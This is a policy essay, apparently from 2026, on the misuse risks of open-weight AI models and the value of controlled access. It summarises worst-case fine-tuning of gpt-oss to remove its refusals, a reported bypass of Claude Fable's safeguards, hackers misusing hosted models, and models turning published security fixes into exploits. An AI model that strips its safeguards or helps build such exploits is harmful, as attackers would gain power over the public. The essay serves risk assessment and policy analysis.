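Cheap text may help fraudsters more than propagandists, because a fraudster doesn't need a large audience. Suppose that one personalised scam message in 10,000 earns $500, or an average of five cents a message. A fraudster who pays someone $1 to write each message loses money, while one who pays a tenth of a cent for a model to write it makes almost five cents on each.

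The evidence about which models fraudsters use is poor. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues, and public accounts don't identify the software. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it for scams. That is encouraging, but a successful scam can cost its victims more money than many warnings save.

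### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers test their models for biological weapons risks before release because waiting for incidents would be too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

Users of downloaded weights can remove such safeguards, so before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused a request, then trained it to be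 as good as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

The researchers compared the biology version with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that didn't refuse requests. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training in hacking helped very little.

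OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model fell short of this threshold. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore judged that the release added little risk.

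OpenAI was judging its own product, but one weakness in the study probably made it overstate how much gpt-oss added. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, so those models' scores probably understate what they can do. A more worrying weakness is that an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues also warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. OpenAI had already begun treating one of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High a month earlier.

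The result is a poor guide to the models of 2026. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for biological safeguards, Anthropic thinks its hosted model Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. It doesn't think the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping experts develop new ones. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning in February that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

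An open-weight model with similar biological ability may already exist, but outsiders know more about how well such models hack. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released, and their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered hacking rather than biology.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

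A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and for some of them first removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which was about 8% of the data. A less strict version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

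The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They still did badly on those questions after 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific papers. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps wouldn't be much for a determined attacker. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, because a fairly harmless research collection of such material and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

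Filtering has other limits. Users can still supply the missing facts in a prompt, as Tse and colleagues warned, and none of the additional safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. The models were small, and the researchers tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original version of the main test, so the researchers removed many questions that a model could guess.

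Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Models trained on biological data such as DNA sequences, rather than on ordinary text, may be even harder to protect. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge can persist in such models after filtering and that others can recover it.

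O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Filtering would not have helped against CopyCop, which only needed a model to rewrite the news. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted provider could combine filtering with controlled access. The provider would leave the dangerous facts out of the weights and let only trusted users' models look them up.

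### Novices in a real laboratory

Knowledge tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much such models help novices.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely on computers, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%.

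In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks like those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading hosted models, including o3, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

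So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did get further through the work on almost every task. From all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders.)

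The altered gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o3, so the trial also suggests that publishing gpt-oss gave novices fairly little practical help. But models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and there seems to have been no comparable trial with newer ones.

Experts had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while forecasters with good track records but no special knowledge of viruses predicted 16%.

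*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AI will help experts before it helps novices, and that helping experts matters more. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skills the novices lacked. If the post is right, the trial studied the people AI was least likely to make dangerous.

### Why a rare catastrophe changes the comparison

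The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell slightly after they saw the trial's results.

If publishing a model doubled this risk from 0.3% to 0.6% a year, the chance of going ten years without such an outbreak would fall only from 97% to 94%. A decade without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the release had not doubled the risk. Yet if an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra risk would amount to an average of 300 deaths a year. Fraud, by contrast, is so common that a doubling would soon show up in the figures for losses.

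The rarity of biological attacks also affects which controls are useful. A hosted provider can protect many people from fraud by banning a fraudster after the first victim, but it has to stop a biological attacker beforehand, because a ban after a pandemic has started protects hardly anyone.

The evidence about the risk could also change after a model is released. Parry and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. A developer could respond to such a result by restricting its model only if it had not released the weights.

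Other people can also make a published model more capable, including by training it on data its developers left out. Evo is an open model trained on DNA, and its developers excluded viruses that infect people. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on a family of those viruses, according to a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted in NTIA's *Public Safety*. Scientists use that family to deliver gene therapy, so this may well have been valuable work.

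### The physical barrier

The main reply is that information may not be the hardest part. NTIA argued in 2024 that an attacker must also physically produce the pathogen or toxin, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. History gives this some support. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. (It did kill people with a chemical weapon.)

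The laboratory trial also supports the reply. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and over 90% still failed. However, five people with almost no experience completed the main tasks using only the internet. The tasks were separate exercises with a harmless virus and fell well short of making a weapon, but these five results suggest that practical skill is less of an obstacle for some people than for others.

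If the physical barrier is high, publishing a model's weights adds little risk, and governments could do more good by controlling dangerous materials than by restricting models. Such controls work whichever model an attacker uses. But the barrier may get lower. Hong and colleagues mention tools that automate laboratory work, which would replace some of the manual skill the novices lacked. Attackers could use those tools with any model whose weights they had already downloaded, including one that was fairly safe to publish at the time.

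## How long controlled access delays the spread of a capability

A developer can keep its own weights private, but it can't stop other people from building a similar model and publishing theirs. Controlled access therefore mostly delays the spread of a capability. Its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. At first it published only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped that holding the model back would give the field time to discuss the consequences. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

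OpenAI waited almost nine months to publish the full GPT-2 model, but the public had a comparable one after six. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, said he had built his own version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a replica of the full model that did about as well on most of their tests. They used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design and explained that its training text came from web pages linked on Reddit, so Gokaslan and Cohen could collect similar text themselves.

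OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions of GPT-2 already released. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

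The delay gave these researchers time to run their tests, but there is no sign that it prevented much harm. By November the replica had been public for more than two months, apparently without causing any trouble.

### How far behind open-weight models are now

Researchers usually measure capability lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding the date when a closed model first matched it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

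The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown daily since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If a new open-weight leader appeared every three months and was always two months behind when released, the lag would average three and a half months. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, so the lag behind the labs' private models may be longer.

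Averages over a longer period are similar. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a different general index. The gap in scores was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months on METR's tests, which measure how long a task a model can complete. In Mozilla's analysis, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubled every 2.2 months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long.

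Open-weight models tend to be further behind at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the main simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

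AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer networks than tasks, and because the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a combined index of hacking tests.

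AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the lag has changed little since July. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Kimi was therefore five months behind at hacking, compared with about two months on Raschka's general index.

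The measured delay also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, or include their questions in the training data by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

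Tests that are too easy can also hide a gap between models. GPT-5.5 seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview at hacking partly because both scored near the maximum on several tests. Epoch AI found that some other comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic announced in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, though extra attempts don't help with a step that DeepSeek always fails.

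### How a developer loses its lead

The simplest way for a capability to spread despite controlled access is for another company to develop it too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by the end of the month AISI had found that GPT-5.5 was close behind. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs each are too few to show which model is better. Anthropic was no longer the only company with the capability, but GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so both companies could still monitor their users.

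Published methods make a capability easier to reproduce, as they did for GPT-2. Published weights can save even more effort. Blanco quotes Z.ai as saying that it built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows a model's main training. This more than doubled the model's score on a test of exploit development in about two months. Another well-funded group could have tried the same with the GLM-5.2 weights.

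A leak can end the delay overnight, as it did with the first LLaMA model.

Finally, rivals can train a model on a hosted model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's outputs to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but poor at hacking, since it may have learned mostly from answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to NIST, the US standards agency. If The Decoder is right, filters that stop a hosted model from answering hacking requests also make its hacking skills harder to copy.

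### Project Glasswing

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could develop sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. The company gave access only to selected companies and other defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of those defenders. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to improved models and to Mozilla becoming much better at directing them and sorting real bugs from false alarms. Some of the increase might therefore have been possible with a model that anyone could use.

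In April, Nathan Lambert expected open-weight models to take longer to catch up than they did. He wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a delay of 6 to 18 months was a good balance between safety and openness. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of around $10,000 a day. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion, less than a tenth as many. GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at developing exploits in Anthropic's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did as well as the later Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, followed in November. Glasswing gave defenders a head start of roughly five to seven months, depending on the comparison.

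The head start was also incomplete because attackers could already do a lot with other hosted models. Uren describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The providers' systems flagged only ten breaches of their rules in more than 1,000 sessions. Keeping weights private delays the spread of a capability only to the extent that the provider also limits what customers can do with it.

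### The June suspension and the GLM releases

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later Amazon told White House officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. That led to an order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because the order was so complicated to follow, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

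The government lifted the restriction about 18 days later. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.2. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reported on 18 June that the model was leading a ranking of open-weight models. Foreign customers who had lost access to Fable 5 could therefore download a capable Chinese model, though CAISI judged it significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

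The suspension gave Anthropic time to strengthen Fable's safeguards, and the model returned in July with a new filter for hacking requests. Resilient Cyber (2026), a security newsletter, notes that the filter also catches more coding and debugging work that is harmless. The order therefore probably made Fable harder to misuse, but 18 days adds little to a lag of several months. The order also gave other countries a reason to avoid American models. Resilient Cyber reports that calls for independence in AI grew louder in France and the Netherlands within days.

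Two months later, on 14 August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and an API but held back the weights for about two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their best hacking models.

### How much repair fits into the delay

A delay postpones misuse, which is worth something even if defenders do nothing. If they use the time to fix flaws, they also reduce the harm that follows. Suppose defenders get a new model L months before attackers do, and that the number of systems vulnerable to the flaws it finds halves every h months. The share still exposed when attackers get the model is:

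Share still exposed = 2^(−L/h)

After a four-month lag, 25% of the systems are still exposed if the number of exposed systems halves every two months, and 63% are still exposed if it halves every six months.

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 71% | 63% | 45% |
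| 24 months | 92% | 89% | 82% |

An extra month of delay helps most when owners repair systems at a moderate speed. Extending the delay from four months to five reduces the share of systems still exposed by about 7 percentage points if h, the time owners take to fix half the exposed systems, is 2 or 6 months, but by less than 3 points if h is 24 months. The extra month also achieves very little if owners fix half the remaining systems every week, because almost none are still exposed after four months.

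Z.ai's two-week delay would leave 84% of systems exposed if h is two months. Two weeks isn't long enough to fix most of the world's software, though it could help a company that updates its customers' machines automatically and already knows what to fix.

The formula underestimates how long repairs take to begin, because defenders have to find a flaw and write a fix before anyone can install it. If this takes two months of a four-month lag, only two months are left for installation. With h at two months, half the systems are still exposed when the lag ends.

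Publishing security fixes can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix in its code and users receiving the update. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model worked out what the fixes were for and developed working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Once attackers have such a model, they can use each of the hundreds of fixes a defender publishes as a clue to a vulnerability. To protect people who are slow to update, Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, but attackers can still study the changed code.

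For some harms, defences take much longer to build than the delay lasts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking. Defences against a new virus take far longer than a few months to build, so the delay would mainly postpone any attack.

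### What the delay costs people outside the trusted group

Glasswing protected people who used the selected companies' software, including those without access to Mythos. It did less for organisations that write their own software or rely on a program whose volunteer maintainers weren't invited. Suppose trusted defenders look after only half of the vulnerable systems and nobody else can fix anything until the model becomes public. With a lag of four months and an h of two months, the exposed share is 62.5% (50% plus a quarter of the other 50%) instead of 25%.

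A developer can reduce this drawback by admitting more defenders, but each additional person increases the chance that someone will misuse the access or lose a password. Resilient Cyber reports that security researchers often complain about filters that send their legitimate work to a weaker model.

Controlled access also delays researchers who need model weights. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, requires them. Studying how to protect an open-weight model can be hard without a comparable one to experiment on.

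Lambert objects that the world shouldn't have to rely on one private company to judge how secure its essential systems are. He argues that strong open-weight models with capabilities close to a dangerous level make it easier for outsiders to assess the threat. The Stimson Center adds that restricting access can distract governments from strengthening their defences. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control over models. A government could both restrict access and strengthen its defences well, and a delay is worth much more if it does.

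### Will China keep allowing open releases?

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the delay depends partly on the Chinese government's decisions. On 17 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, said countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading this as a promise. In the same speech Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Chinese policy stresses both development and security but does not settle how to balance them.

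Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights if it wanted to. It has probably allowed them to so far because open models spread Chinese technology abroad, help start-ups attract investors and talent, and undercut expensive American services. Another likely reason is that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to serve many users while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets others supply the computing.

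Webster doubts that China will crack down on open models when they start helping dissidents, though some observers expect it. He reasons that the government already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience, and he considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. He made this argument in mid-August, when GLM-5.3's weights were still private. Z.ai and Moonshot have since published two models that are much better at hacking than their predecessors, so if there is a level of risk that Beijing won't accept, open models hadn't reached it by November.

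If China stopped new releases, the lag would be no longer than that of the best American open-weight model. Raschka finds that this model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese ban would therefore have added at most about three months to the lag, assuming Amazon would have published Ergo without Chinese competition. People who had already downloaded Kimi and GLM could also keep improving them, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.
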